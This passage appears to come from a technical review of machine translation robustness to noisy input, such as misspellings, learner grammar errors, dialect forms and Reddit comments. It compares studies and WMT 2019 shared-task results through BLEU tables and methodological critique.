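Belinkov and Bisk's program misspelt every word in the talks that had a recorded error, which was up to about half of all words. It picked from a table of each word's misspellings with equal probability, so a rare misspelling was as likely as a common one. It did this regardless of the sentence, so a wrong verb ending that a learner produced in one grammatical context could turn up in a different one.

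The bigger problem is that the training text and the test text took their misspellings from the same table. The German table covered 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, or about 3,400 misspellings. The German training text has about four million words, and the program replaced 37% of them, so each misspelling occurred more than 400 times on average. With that many examples, a model can learn "erfaren" as just another German word without learning anything general about missing letters.

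Belinkov and Bisk knew about the overlap and checked whether it reduced the share of test words missing from the training text. They found about the same share with natural errors as with clean text. This doesn't remove the concern, because if the misspellings in the test had been new to the model, the share should have gone up, as it did for every kind of synthetic noise.

Karpukhin and colleagues tested this more directly by dividing the natural misspellings into two sets, training a model on one and testing it on the other. The model performed much like one trained without noise. They don't give the scores, and suggest that the real misspellings may not have been varied enough for the model to generalise. Still, most of the improvement to 36.00 probably came from memorised misspellings. A developer with a list of real errors can avoid overstating the benefit by keeping some of them out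 of training and testing on those.

The table also helps explain the drop to 28.77 on clean French. Any word with a recorded misspelling was always misspelt in training, so the model never saw its correct form. This affected about 40% of the words in the training text. Adding sentences with keyboard slips brought the clean score back to 38.47, perhaps because those words then also appeared with only one letter wrong.

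### Deletions and insertions

Karpukhin and colleagues used the same kind of test as Belinkov and Bisk, with the same three languages, TED talks and sources of human errors. Their training noise was entirely synthetic. They trained a Transformer whose encoder builds words from letters, using about 200,000 sentence pairs per language. Besides the maximum amount of noise, they tested a milder version in which the program attempted to misspell only a quarter of the words:

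| Source language | Words misspelt in the test | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 10% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| German | 39% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| French | 13% | 30.48 | 34.07 |
| French | 54% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| Czech | 6% | 24.31 | 24.91 |
| Czech | 25% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

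Noisy training recovered about half of the lost BLEU points in German, 28% to 39% in French and about a fifth in Czech. The training data contained none of the human misspellings except by chance, so memorisation can't explain these gains.

To see which operations mattered, Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models with only one of them, and then with all but one. These are the scores at the highest noise level, where the model trained on clean text scored 12.49 and the full mixture 23.34:

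| Operation | Only this operation | All operations except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion is by far the most useful operation. A model trained with deletions in 10% of the words did better than one trained with the other three operations together, even though the second model's training data presumably had about three times as much noise. Substitution didn't help on its own but added three points as part of the mixture. Leaving out swapping, the most common operation in earlier studies, barely lowered the score.

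The two studies got fairly similar results with the operations they both used. Training on swaps alone changed the German score on natural errors by −0.7 points in Belinkov and Bisk's study and by +1.6 in Karpukhin and colleagues'. Training on single-letter replacements changed it by −0.1 and −0.5, though Belinkov and Bisk chose the new letter from neighbouring keys and Karpukhin and colleagues chose it at random. The large gains appear only with deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk didn't try, although missing letters were one of the two main kinds of error in their German sample.

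So the dispute is largely about which synthetic noise to use, though other differences between the experiments may have contributed to it. Belinkov and Bisk used an older recurrent model, put noise into every sufficiently long word and created the noisy training text once. Karpukhin and colleagues used a Transformer, left most words clean and generated new errors on every pass through the data. Neither team varied these choices one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

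How well the operations match the errors also seems to matter across languages. Karpukhin and colleagues counted how many of the human misspellings a single deletion, insertion, substitution or swap could produce. Their figures add up to 66% for German and 36% for French, and German also recovered more. Czech doesn't fit the pattern, since the operations cover 55% of its errors but it recovered the least. Most of the Czech errors they cover are substitutions, and Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that random substitutions imitate real ones poorly. A Czech learner is much more likely to write "s" for "z" than "q" for "z", but a program that picks letters at random produces both equally often.

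The size of the drop depends on how much noise is in the test. With 39% of German words misspelt, the noise-trained model scored almost 11 points below the ordinary model's score on clean text. With 10% misspelt, it scored 3 points below. Most people's error rates are closer to 10%, or lower, so the loss in practice is smaller than the largest drops in either study.

### Social media text

Karpukhin and colleagues found that training on synthetic noise, which had helped with misspellings, made little difference on MTNT's Reddit comments. The English–French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6, and the French–English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1. They call the finding preliminary because they didn't try many kinds of noise.

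One reason is that MTNT contains few misspellings. In the German experiment, noisy training lowered the score by 0.67 points on clean text and raised it by 3.39 points when 10% of the words were misspelt. A straight line between these two results crosses zero at about 1.6% of words, so below that rate noisy training would lower the score. MTNT's English test comments have about 2.2 misspellings per 100 words, only slightly above this. That suggests a result near zero, though the estimate is rough because it comes from another language pair and a different kind of text.

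The other reason is that MTNT's unusual forms are often more than small slips. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of "catho" for the French "catholique", which would take five deletions, but their program makes at most one change per word. It is even less able to produce new words, names, emoticons or English terms in French comments.

Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate this kind of text more closely. They started with a small French–English model trained on European Parliament proceedings. Then they added noise to 100,000 of the sentence pairs, at rates based on the errors in MTNT:

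- Spelling (4% of words): add or drop a letter.
- Grammar (1.5%): insert a common function word at random, a crude imitation of a grammatical error.
- Profanity (0.7%): insert a swear word in the French and its translation in the English.
- Emoticons (0.2%): insert the same emoticon on both sides.

Further training on these pairs lowered the score on MTNT from 14.42 to 13.53. In a separate test on clean text, adding profanity reduced translation quality the most. Vaibhav and colleagues suggest that inserting profanity at random positions doesn't reflect how people swear.

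Their other method learns the noise from data. *Back-translation* usually means making extra training pairs by machine-translating target-language text into the source language. Here it was a round trip:

1. Train one French–English and one English–French model on TED talks and the MTNT training data.
2. Translate 100,000 clean French sentences from the parliamentary data into English and back into French.
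3. Pair the resulting French, which is now less formal and contains mistakes, with the original English translations.
4. Train the first model further on these pairs.

In one version, every sentence carried a tag that showed which dataset it came from. By adding the MTNT tag to the parliamentary sentences, Vaibhav and colleagues could ask for output in the style of Reddit. They also fine-tuned each of the resulting models on about 20,000 real pairs from MTNT:

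| Extra training before the real MTNT data | BLEU on MTNT | After fine-tuning on MTNT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.42 | 23.74 |
| TED talks | 10.92 | 24.10 |
| Noise made by rule | 13.53 | 25.05 |
| Round trip without tags | 18.71 | 24.84 |
| Round trip with tags | 20.49 | 25.75 |

Fine-tuning directly on pairs from MTNT gives 23.74, and the round trip raises this to 25.75. That increase is the fair measure of the round trip, and it is useful but much smaller than the gain from 14.42 to 20.49 that Vaibhav and colleagues stress. They stress the larger gain because the translation model hadn't yet trained on any Reddit text. But the models that made the noise had, using pairs from MTNT, and anyone who has those pairs can fine-tune on them directly.

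The rule-based noise also looks better in the last column, where it adds 1.3 points. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the noise, because there was no comparison with clean versions of the same 100,000 parliamentary sentences. Even extra training on TED talks, which lowered the score at first, added 0.4 points after fine-tuning.

### The cost on clean text

Noisy training can make the translation of clean text worse, and for many services most of the input is fairly clean. These results show how much the cost varies:

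| Test text and training noise | Clean text | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| French talks, natural errors wherever the table had one | 42.54 → 28.77 | 17.42 → 36.00 |
| French talks, scrambling and keyboard slips in every word | 42.54 → 39.23 | 17.42 → 18.71 |
| German talks, four random operations in 40% of words | 34.20 → 33.53 | 27.93 → 31.32 |
| Czech user text, errors sampled from corrections | 50.9 → 50.5 | 43.3 → 47.0 |

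The first two rows come from Belinkov and Bisk, the third from Karpukhin and colleagues (with 10% of the test words misspelt) and the last from Náplava and colleagues. The losses are large only in the experiments without clean training text, and are below one point when the training text still contains many correctly spelt words.

The last row is the most relevant to a working service because it comes from the website test described earlier, in which people made all the errors.

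A developer can use figures like these to decide whether noisy training is worthwhile. If it gains g points on noisy messages and loses c points on clean ones, the average improves when the share of noisy messages is greater than

c / (c + g)

For the Czech system this is 0.4 / (0.4 + 3.7), or about 10%. BLEU doesn't average over messages in quite this way, so the result is only a guide. If less than about 10% of messages are noisy, the developer could keep the ordinary system, or use the noise-trained one only for messages that look noisy.

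The noise rate in training should probably be close to the rate in the users' text. Náplava and colleagues varied the rate when training a program that analyses Czech grammar, and it always did best when trained near the test text's own error rate. They didn't repeat this for translation. Across their tasks, the model trained on clean text did better at very low noise levels, but the noise-trained models overtook it at some point below about 5% of words changed.

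### More realistic noise

Since 2019 researchers have looked for noise that is closer to what people write and still easy to produce. For typos, one approach models the keyboard and the typist. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MulTypo, a program that replaces letters with their neighbours on each language's keyboard layout and swaps letters only if they are typed with different hands. It picks long words more often than short ones and makes more errors towards the middle and end of a word.

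People found MulTypo's noise more convincing than random noise. English speakers judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for sentences altered by the same operations without a keyboard model. The difference was statistically significant in eleven of twelve languages. In Arabic, the random noise seemed slightly more natural.

It is less clear that the extra realism matters for translation. Zhao and colleagues also took real errors from a collection of Wikipedia edits that *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) provides, so the lookup table of human errors is still in use. They compared all three kinds of noise on Gemma-3-4B, a small open language model:

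| Words with an error | Random letters | MulTypo | Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.47 | 35.35 | 35.20 |
| 40% | 30.16 | 31.39 | 28.12 |
| 70% | 24.21 | 29.68 | 22.47 |

The figures are translation scores, where higher is better. At 10%, the three kinds of noise have nearly the same effect. At higher rates, MulTypo does much less damage than the real Wikipedia edits, and random letters come closer to matching them. Some of the damage from the Wikipedia edits isn't due to spelling, because the collection includes replacements that change a word's meaning. Zhao and colleagues tested existing models and didn't train any on MulTypo's output, so it's still unknown whether that output would be better training noise than random letters.

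For large language models, researchers can add the noise to ordinary text before any training on translation. Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025), in *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts Makes Decoder-based Language Models Robust*, continued the general training of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on text with altered letters. The models then did better on tasks with real typos as well as artificial ones.

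Srivastava and Chiang used a similar method with Llama-2-7B and tested it on German, Italian and Arabic dialects. The nine tasks involved classifying sentences or labelling words, not translation. Random letter noise gave the best result in six of them. For example, accuracy at recognising what German dialect speakers were asking for rose from 61.1% to 71.2%.

However, their comparison includes continued training on clean text, which raised the same figure to 65.4%. Averaged over the nine tasks, clean text improved the scores by 2.8 points and letter noise by 4.3, so about two thirds of the gain didn't require noise. Without this comparison, the whole gain would appear to come from the noise. The noise also seems to have an effect, because the gains from letter noise were largest where the model's internal values for dialect and standard sentences had become more similar. The gains from clean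 training didn't show this pattern.

Training with random letters worked much worse for translation from dialects and closely related languages. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on 100,000 sentence pairs from a major language, such as Italian. They first changed the source sentences to resemble an invented relative of that language. Their program replaces sounds with similar sounds, changes word endings and alters function words such as prepositions. It applies each change consistently throughout an invented language. For example, the Italian phrase "sta per accadere" ("is about to happen") became "zta ber accadere".

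They then tested the models on real relatives of the major languages, such as Sicilian. For varieties that the original model translated poorly, the method improved BLEU by an average of 4.1 points with M2M-100, a multilingual translation model, and by 3.2 points with the language model Aya-23. Fine-tuning on text with random changes to letters and words improved BLEU by 0.4 and 0.1 points respectively, the same as fine-tuning on the unchanged text.

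This seems to contradict Srivastava and Chiang, who also tried the part of Bafna and colleagues' program that changes sounds and found that random letters usually worked better. However, Bafna and colleagues also changed endings and function words, and their random noise replaced some words with unrelated ones, which could have made it less useful. The tasks also differ, because a classifier only has to recognise that a sentence is about setting an alarm, while a translation system has to identify every important word. It would therefore be risky to choose training noise for a translation system based on classification results.

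To imitate informal online language, a program can combine letter changes with lists of known forms. In *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024) applied twelve such operations, including social media abbreviations, slang, words that sound alike, keyboard slips and missing spaces, to two million English sentences. They trained a network to give each altered sentence nearly the same internal representation as the clean one. Scores improved by a factor of up to 11 on artificial noise, but by a factor of 2 at most on real tweets and Reddit posts. The training did help with natural noise, but a test on artificial noise alone would have greatly overstated the benefit. The network represents sentences but doesn't translate them, so the benefit for translation would need a separate test.

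Some developers now avoid the problem by training on real posts with machine-made translations. *Redefining Machine Translation on Social Network Services with Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter model for Chinese and English that has been used on a commercial service. Two language models translated Chinese posts into English and back, and the team used the difference between their round-trip BLEU scores to select a varied sample of 600,000 examples. People rewrote translations when both candidates were poor.

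This approach captures slang, emojis and memes without hand-written rules. However, the language models may mistranslate a post, and the error then becomes training data. With noise injection, the translation is as reliable as in the original sentence pair, unless the noise has destroyed the meaning. Guo and colleagues didn't compare the two methods, but these could be complementary, with injected noise covering typos and real posts covering expressions that no spelling rule would produce.

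## Grammatical errors by language learners

Every word in the sentence "She explain me the rules in Monday" has its standard spelling, so training on letter errors doesn't prepare a system for it, and a spelling checker that looks up single words would find nothing to correct. Plenty of text contains grammatical errors like these. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, note that English and French each have more than twice as many second-language speakers as native speakers.

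### Which errors change the translation

Take the made-up sentence "The doctor sends the results to the patients", which is "El médico envía los resultados a los pacientes" in Spanish. A learner could get it wrong in several ways:

| Error | What the learner writes | Effect on a faithful Spanish translation |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | The doctor **send** the results to the patients. | None, because "the doctor" still requires "envía". |
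| Article | **A** doctor sends the results to the patients. | "El médico" becomes "Un médico", which could be any doctor. |
| Noun number | The doctor sends the **result** to the patients. | "Los resultados" becomes "el resultado", so there is only one. |
| Preposition | The doctor sends the results **for** the patients. | "A" becomes "para", and somebody else may now be receiving the results. |

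"The doctor send" breaks a rule of English, so the input contains evidence of the error. The other three sentences are grammatical but don't mean what the writer intended. An accurate translation of them will mislead the reader, and only the surrounding text could reveal the mistake.

Other errors only partly reveal what the writer meant. "The verdicts is not yet final" could be about one verdict or several, but a Spanish translation must be either singular or plural. Some article errors, such as "a apple" for "an apple", don't affect the translation because Spanish doesn't distinguish "a" from "an".

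### Adding learners' errors to the training text

Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers*, tested whether synthetic grammatical errors in the training data would help. Their model belongs to an earlier generation, a Transformer that they trained from scratch on two million English–Spanish sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They added the errors as follows:

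1. Count the errors in NUCLE, a collection of essays by students at the National University of Singapore that annotators had corrected and labelled.
2. From the counts, estimate P(w′ | w), the probability that a student writes w′ where w is correct. For articles and prepositions, w or w′ can also be nothing at all.
3. Use a parser, a program that identifies grammatical structure, to find the places in a clean sentence where such an error could occur.
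4. Pick one place and one replacement according to these probabilities.

They made separate training and test sets for articles, prepositions, noun number and verb agreement, with one error per sentence where possible. For comparison, they made another set by deleting one letter per sentence. These are some of the BLEU scores on news text:

| Training text | Clean | Missing letter | Article | Preposition | Noun number | Agreement |
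|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 33.0 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| Clean and missing letters | 32.9 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 29.5 | 32.0 |
| Clean and noun number | 32.5 | 29.4 | 30.7 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 31.6 |
| Clean and all five errors | 32.7 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 30.6 | 32.0 |

The second row shows that letter noise and grammatical errors need separate treatment. Training on missing letters recovered about half of the loss from missing letters, but changed the scores on grammatical errors by at most 0.2 points. Training on noun-number errors slightly lowered the scores on the other grammatical errors.

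Anastasopoulos and colleagues write that the model trained on all five types of error beat the ordinary model on every noisy test set, but their scores show a worthwhile gain only for missing letters and noun number. There was no gain for prepositions or agreement, perhaps because the ordinary model lost only about a point on them to begin with.

That average loss is small, but the effects of individual errors vary widely. In the 2018 preprint of the study, Anastasopoulos and colleagues report that writing "with" for "in" lowered the ordinary model's score by 6.7 points, and writing "for" instead of "on" lowered it by 6.0. When the training data included all five errors, these losses fell to 1.7 and 0.1. Leaving out "in" lowered the score by just under two points with either model. Swapping "a" and "an" had no effect, but writing "a" for "the" led to a loss of 4.1 points.

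### Results on real learners' text

For a more realistic test, Anastasopoulos and colleagues used JFLEG, a collection of about 1,500 sentences by non-native writers of English, each with four corrected versions. Two professional translators each translated half of the original sentences into Spanish without seeing the corrections. They were told to translate fluently and not to reproduce the errors.

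| Half of the data | Training text | Corrected sentences (average) | Original sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Clean only | 32.4 | 31.1 |
| Development | Clean and all five errors | 32.1 | 32.2 |
| Test | Clean only | 28.6 | 26.2 |
| Test | Clean and all five errors | 27.8 | 26.8 |

On the test half, synthetic errors in training reduced the loss from 2.4 to 1.0 points. This looks better than it is, because more than half of the reduction comes from a lower score on the corrected sentences. The gain on what learners actually wrote was 0.6 points. (The text of the published paper gives larger figures, such as a loss of 3.1 points, which don't match its own table.)

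The break-even formula from the previous section, c / (c + g), gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) for the test half, so the training would help overall only if more than about 57% of the input were learners' text. For the development half, the threshold is about 21%. Because the two thresholds differ so much, a developer would have to repeat the comparison on their own users' text.

One likely reason for the modest gain is that the training sentences had one error each, whereas a JFLEG sentence needs 3.8 corrections on average. JFLEG's annotators also rewrote awkward phrases, which none of the five kinds of synthetic error imitates.

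Researchers still generate synthetic learner errors in much the same way. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) describes a program that inserts article, preposition, verb and spelling errors in the proportions found in three learner corpora. It alters 5% to 30% of the words, on the grounds that learners typically get 10% to 20% wrong. Anastasopoulos and colleagues estimated only 3.5% to 5% for JFLEG, so the rate evidently depends a lot on the writers and on how researchers count errors.

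A language model can also learn to produce learners' errors. Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned one on texts with marked errors and used its essays to train automatic graders. With larger amounts of data, these graders outperformed those trained on ordinary synthetic essays in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nobody seems to have used such essays to train translation systems. Doing so would also require a reliable translation of each essay.

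When a language model translates, a learner's errors can appear in the instruction as well as in the text to translate. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) tested six models with errors only in the instruction. Learner-like phrasing ("You translate this text to…") did little harm, while misspellings did more. The errors mostly led to extra text around the translation or output in the wrong language. The choice of prompt usually mattered more than the errors in it.

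### Which errors do the most damage

Anastasopoulos also studied a much stronger system of the same period, the English–German winner of the 2018 WMT competition, which combined six Transformers. The study used 218,500 English sentences from six collections with corrections. These sentences have no German reference translations, so the analysis compares the system's outputs for the original and corrected versions.

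The two outputs were identical for about 32% of sentences with one error, 13% with two and 6% with three. Beginners' sentences needed 3.4 corrections on average, and 18% had identical outputs. Sentences by advanced learners and by native speakers needed an average of 1.8 corrections, and 29% in each group had identical outputs. At least by this measure, being a native speaker made little difference when the number of errors was the same.

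The type of error did make a difference. Among sentences with a single error, these types were the easiest and hardest for the system:

| Type of error | Identical outputs |
|---|---|
| Verb inflection ("danceing") | 22% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 22% |
| Capitals and spacing ("weatherrelated") | 19% |
| Verb form | 17% |
| Word order ("know already") | 17% |
| Wrong verb | 7% |
| Wrong adverb | 7% |
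| Wrong noun | 6% |
| Other | 5% |
| Wrong conjunction | 3% |

Only the order is safe to use. The percentages can't be right as they stand, because single-error sentences reach 32% overall, but no single type exceeds 22%.

The easy errors leave the intended meaning clear. Subword units also help with some of them, since "danceing" and "dancing" both end in the unit "ing". The hard errors mostly involve a wrong word that makes sense in the sentence. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an English test question with "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", which the German translation faithfully renders as "Pflanzen" ("plants"). Anastasopoulos points out that one could reasonably want a system to translate such errors faithfully, because its job is to convey what the source means.

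A single error can also affect the translation of distant words. In one example, correcting "simle" to "smiles" near the end of a sentence changed three words in the German translation, one of them six words before the expected place. But one of the changes was from "möchte" to "will", which are practically interchangeable there, so a changed translation isn't always wrong.

### What happens inside the model

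In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) examined the encoder, which processes the source, to learn how a model translates an ungrammatical sentence correctly. They studied OPUS-MT and three multilingual models, M2M-100, mBART and NLLB. The texts were European Parliament debates, translated from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Dutch and from French into Spanish. A program put one wrong article, preposition or noun number into each sentence where it could.

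These errors lowered COMET scores by 0.3 to 3.0 points. French preposition errors caused the largest losses. The program chose replacements for French prepositions at random, whereas for English it followed the frequencies in learners' essays, so the French errors were probably less natural.

The team then fine-tuned the encoders on sentences with one kind of error and tested them on the same kind. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on the clean versions of those sentences. For NLLB from English to Spanish, the losses in COMET points were:

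| Version of the model | Article | Noun number | Preposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned on clean text | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned on errors | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Fine-tuning on errors nearly eliminated the loss in translation quality, and scores on clean text were about as high as after fine-tuning on clean text. Fine-tuning only the decoder worked less well, which suggests that robustness to these errors depends mainly on how the model represents the source sentence.

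Issam and colleagues studied what changes in the encoder by training a *probe* for each layer. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal values for a word (its representation) to predict whether the word is wrong. They measured each probe's F1 score, which is 1 if it finds every wrong word without false alarms. The scores generally rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. For wrong noun number, the best score was 0.48 in English–Spanish and 0.84 in French–Spanish. The mistake is easier to spot in French because articles and adjectives usually show whether the noun should be singular or plural.

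They also compared the wrong words with the correct ones:

distance = 1 − CKA(W′, W)

Here W′ contains the representations of the wrong words in a given layer, and W contains those of the correct words in the same sentences. CKA measures the similarity of the two sets on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance mostly shrank from layer to layer, although for prepositions it grew again towards the end. After fine-tuning on errors, the distance fell almost to zero in most cases, and the probes became less accurate in the deeper layers. Issam and colleagues conclude that the encoder first detects the error and then corrects it by moving the wrong word's representation towards the correct word's.

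Finally, the researchers looked for the parts of the encoder that bring the representation of a wrong word closer to that of its correct form. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which let the representation of one word take in information from other words. The researchers switched off one head at a time and measured the distance between the two representations. They call the heads that reduce this distance *robustness heads*.

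When an English article was wrong, the robustness heads gave most weight to adjectives and nouns. For wrong prepositions, they gave most weight to verbs, nouns and determiners such as "the". Fine-tuning on errors hardly changed this pattern. In NLLB, for example, the average attention from wrong French articles to nouns rose only from 0.051 to 0.053. But after fine-tuning, the robustness heads were more often the heads with the greatest influence on the wrong word, especially in the deeper layers. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make the model rely more on an attention pattern it already had.

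The probes can't prove that detection comes first and leads to correction. A successful probe shows that a representation contains information about the error, but the rest of the model may not use it. As Issam and colleagues acknowledge, the distance could also shrink simply because the two words share the same context and each layer mixes in more of it. Their comparison with clean fine-tuning is better evidence, because clean fine-tuning left the distance much further from zero. But CKA compares whole sets of words, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that each word moved towards its own correct form. The team also didn't measure how switching off the robustness heads affected the translations.

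The errors were synthetic and the models fairly small, and large language models may work differently. *M-GATE* (2026) found that most language models preserve meaning well when translating major languages but are near chance at judging whether a sentence is grammatical. So a model's failure to point out an error is weak evidence of whether it can translate the sentence.

### When a non-standard form isn't an error

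All these studies compare a text with a corrected version, so somebody has to decide what needs correcting. That decision is contentious when the writer speaks a regional variety with its own grammar. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists "He want to see how we talk" and "My uncle staying there" as examples of regular features of Singapore English. Anastasopoulos and colleagues took their error statistics from essays by students in Singapore. A missing "-s" may well be an error in an academic essay, but the same student could properly leave it out in a message to a friend.

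Whether "He want" is labelled a mistake or a dialect form makes no difference to its translation, but the label matters for other forms. In African American English, "John be running" describes something that happens continuously or repeatedly, as *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023) explains. A program that treats "be" as a mistake for "is" would pair the sentence with a translation of "John is running", and a model trained on such pairs would learn the wrong meaning.

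Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, argue that systems should cope with unusual word endings, whether or not they count as errors, because both second-language speakers and speakers of many dialects use them. Their program, Morpheus, changes the endings of nouns, verbs and adjectives, choosing those that harm the translation most. An English–French Transformer scored 43.2 BLEU on the original news text, 30.4 when all of these words had random endings, and 20.6 with the endings Morpheus chose. In one case, changing two words led the system to translate a report of an Israeli air strike as a French sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Congo.

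Native speakers of American English thought that 91% of a sample of the most damaging sentences could have come from a person, but only 26% from a native speaker. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus doesn't follow the distribution of real learners' errors. It shows how badly a system can fail, but not how often that happens. Fine-tuning on altered endings raised the score on the Morpheus sentences to 31.8 but lowered the score on clean text by 3.3 points.

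Small models still have this weakness. Issam and colleagues (2026) report that Morpheus lowered the score of a small English–German text model from 26.7 to 13.2 BLEU. The model was a baseline in a paper mainly about speech translation.

Rules based on real dialects would make a fairer test. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) converts standard English into other varieties using rules taken from the linguistics literature and checked by native speakers. The converted text is only approximate, because speakers use each feature at different rates, as *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) points out. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), Singapore English caused the largest drop in performance of the dialects tested, but the task was question answering, not translation.

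Language models may also be biased towards the standard form. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models preferred Standard American English even when the user wrote African American English, and that grammatical features triggered this preference most strongly. A model with this preference might well translate "John be running" as though it were a mistake.

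Test sets can hide such a mistake. The JFLEG translators had to treat each sentence as if it were grammatical, and a translator who doesn't know the variety could follow that instruction and still write the equivalent of "is running" in the target language. The reference would then contain the same mistake as the system's output, and the output would be scored as correct. A speaker of the regional variety should therefore explain what a sentence means before anyone corrects or translates it.

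## What worked in the 2019 and 2020 robustness shared tasks

The experiments described so far are hard to compare because each team chose its own training data, languages and test text. A *shared task* removes most of these differences. The organisers publish training data and then a new test set without its reference translations. Teams submit their systems' translations, and the organisers score them all in the same way. WMT ran shared tasks on robustness in 2019 and 2020. Scores rose a great deal, mostly because teams improved their training in general and adapted their systems to Reddit, while techniques aimed specifically at noise added little.

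### The 2019 task

*Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) describes a task on translating Reddit comments from English to French and Japanese, and from each of those languages to English. The organisers wanted systems that could handle misspellings, grammatical errors and informal language, and they wanted teams to find good uses for the much larger amounts of text from other sources. They collected new test sets of 1,111 to 1,401 items per direction in the same way as MTNT.

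In the "constrained" track, teams could train only on listed data, which included MTNT's training pairs, about 41 million general sentence pairs for French–English and 3.9 million for Japanese–English, and untranslated text such as news and Reddit comments. The "unconstrained" track allowed any data. The call for participation gave teams one week between the release of the test sets and the deadline. Eleven teams made 23 submissions, 21 of them constrained.

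Professional translators then compared each output with the source and the reference, and rated both the output and the reference from 1 to 100. According to NAVER LABS Europe's *Improving the robustness of neural machine translation to social media text*, 51 to 70 meant an understandable translation with few errors, and 71 to 90 a very good one with a couple of minor mistakes. The table gives BLEU followed by the average human rating:

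| Team | English–French | French–English | English–Japanese | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.1 | 25.6 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Naver Labs Europe | 41.4 / 75.5 | 47.9 / 85.3 | 17.7 / 63.9 | 16.4 / 74.1 |
| Charles University, Prague | 38.5 / 66.3 | 44.8 / 82.0 | – | – |
| Baidu and Oregon State | 36.4 / 71.5 | 43.6 / 80.6 | – | – |
| Johns Hopkins | – | 40.2 / 76.3 | 14.7 / 58.5 | 12.0 / 65.4 |
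| NTT | – | – | 16.9 / 66.5 | 14.8 / 71.3 |
| Carnegie Mellon | – | 32.3 / 58.2 | – | – |
| NICT | – | – | 11.1 / 44.7 | 7.6 / 49.1 |
| FOKUS | 24.2 / 52.5 | 29.9 / 62.6 | – | 6.4 / 48.5 |

The largest gain over the baseline was 22.33 BLEU points, achieved by Naver Labs from French to English. *Robust Machine Translation with Domain Sensitive Pseudo-Sources* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a leaderboard with one French–English entry almost five points below the baseline and three English–French entries below it. Li and colleagues are therefore not quite right that every submission improved greatly on the baseline.

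BLEU and the human ratings had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every direction, but this overstates how reliable BLEU was. English–French had only four rated systems, and one was far behind the others. Without it, the correlation is about 0.5. Prague had a higher BLEU score than Baidu and Oregon State in this direction but a clearly lower human rating. For English–Japanese, the translators preferred NTT to Naver Labs, although NTT's BLEU score was lower. Li and colleagues found that NTT's system used more colloquial Japanese, perhaps because the team had fine-tuned it on Reddit text.

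### Cleaning and selecting the training data

Some of the largest gains came from removing bad sentence pairs. The Naver team noticed that its first French–English models sometimes copied the French sentence instead of translating it. The models also produced *hallucinations*, fluent text unrelated to the source. One model translated a comment meaning "You got yourself a champion it seems!" as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!"

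The team traced the hallucinations to CommonCrawl, a collection of pairs from the web, and tried several filters. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* gives these results for the roughly 1,000 comments in the original MTNT test set:

| Training data | Outputs in French | Hallucinations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 126 | 46 | 34.4 |
| Without pairs in the wrong language | 0 | 29 | 37.7 |
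| Also without pairs of very unequal length | 0 | 10 | 39.6 |
| Also without pairs that fail an attention test | 0 | 0 | 38.7 |
| Language and length filters, no CommonCrawl | 0 | 0 | 35.2 |

The attention test measures how strongly the model draws on each source word. During a hallucination, the model gave almost all its attention to the end-of-sentence marker and hardly any to the words. The team saw the same pattern when they made the model process a badly matched training pair. They used all three filters in the final system, which lowered BLEU slightly but eliminated the hallucinations. Leaving out CommonCrawl altogether lowered BLEU by several points, although it made up only 8% of the lines.

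Post and Duh (2019), in *JHU 2019 Robustness Task System Description*, started from 2.2 million pairs of parliamentary proceedings and news commentary. To choose more pairs, they trained two small models, one for each direction, and scored each candidate as follows:

score = exp(−(|s₁ − s₂| + ½(s₁ + s₂)))

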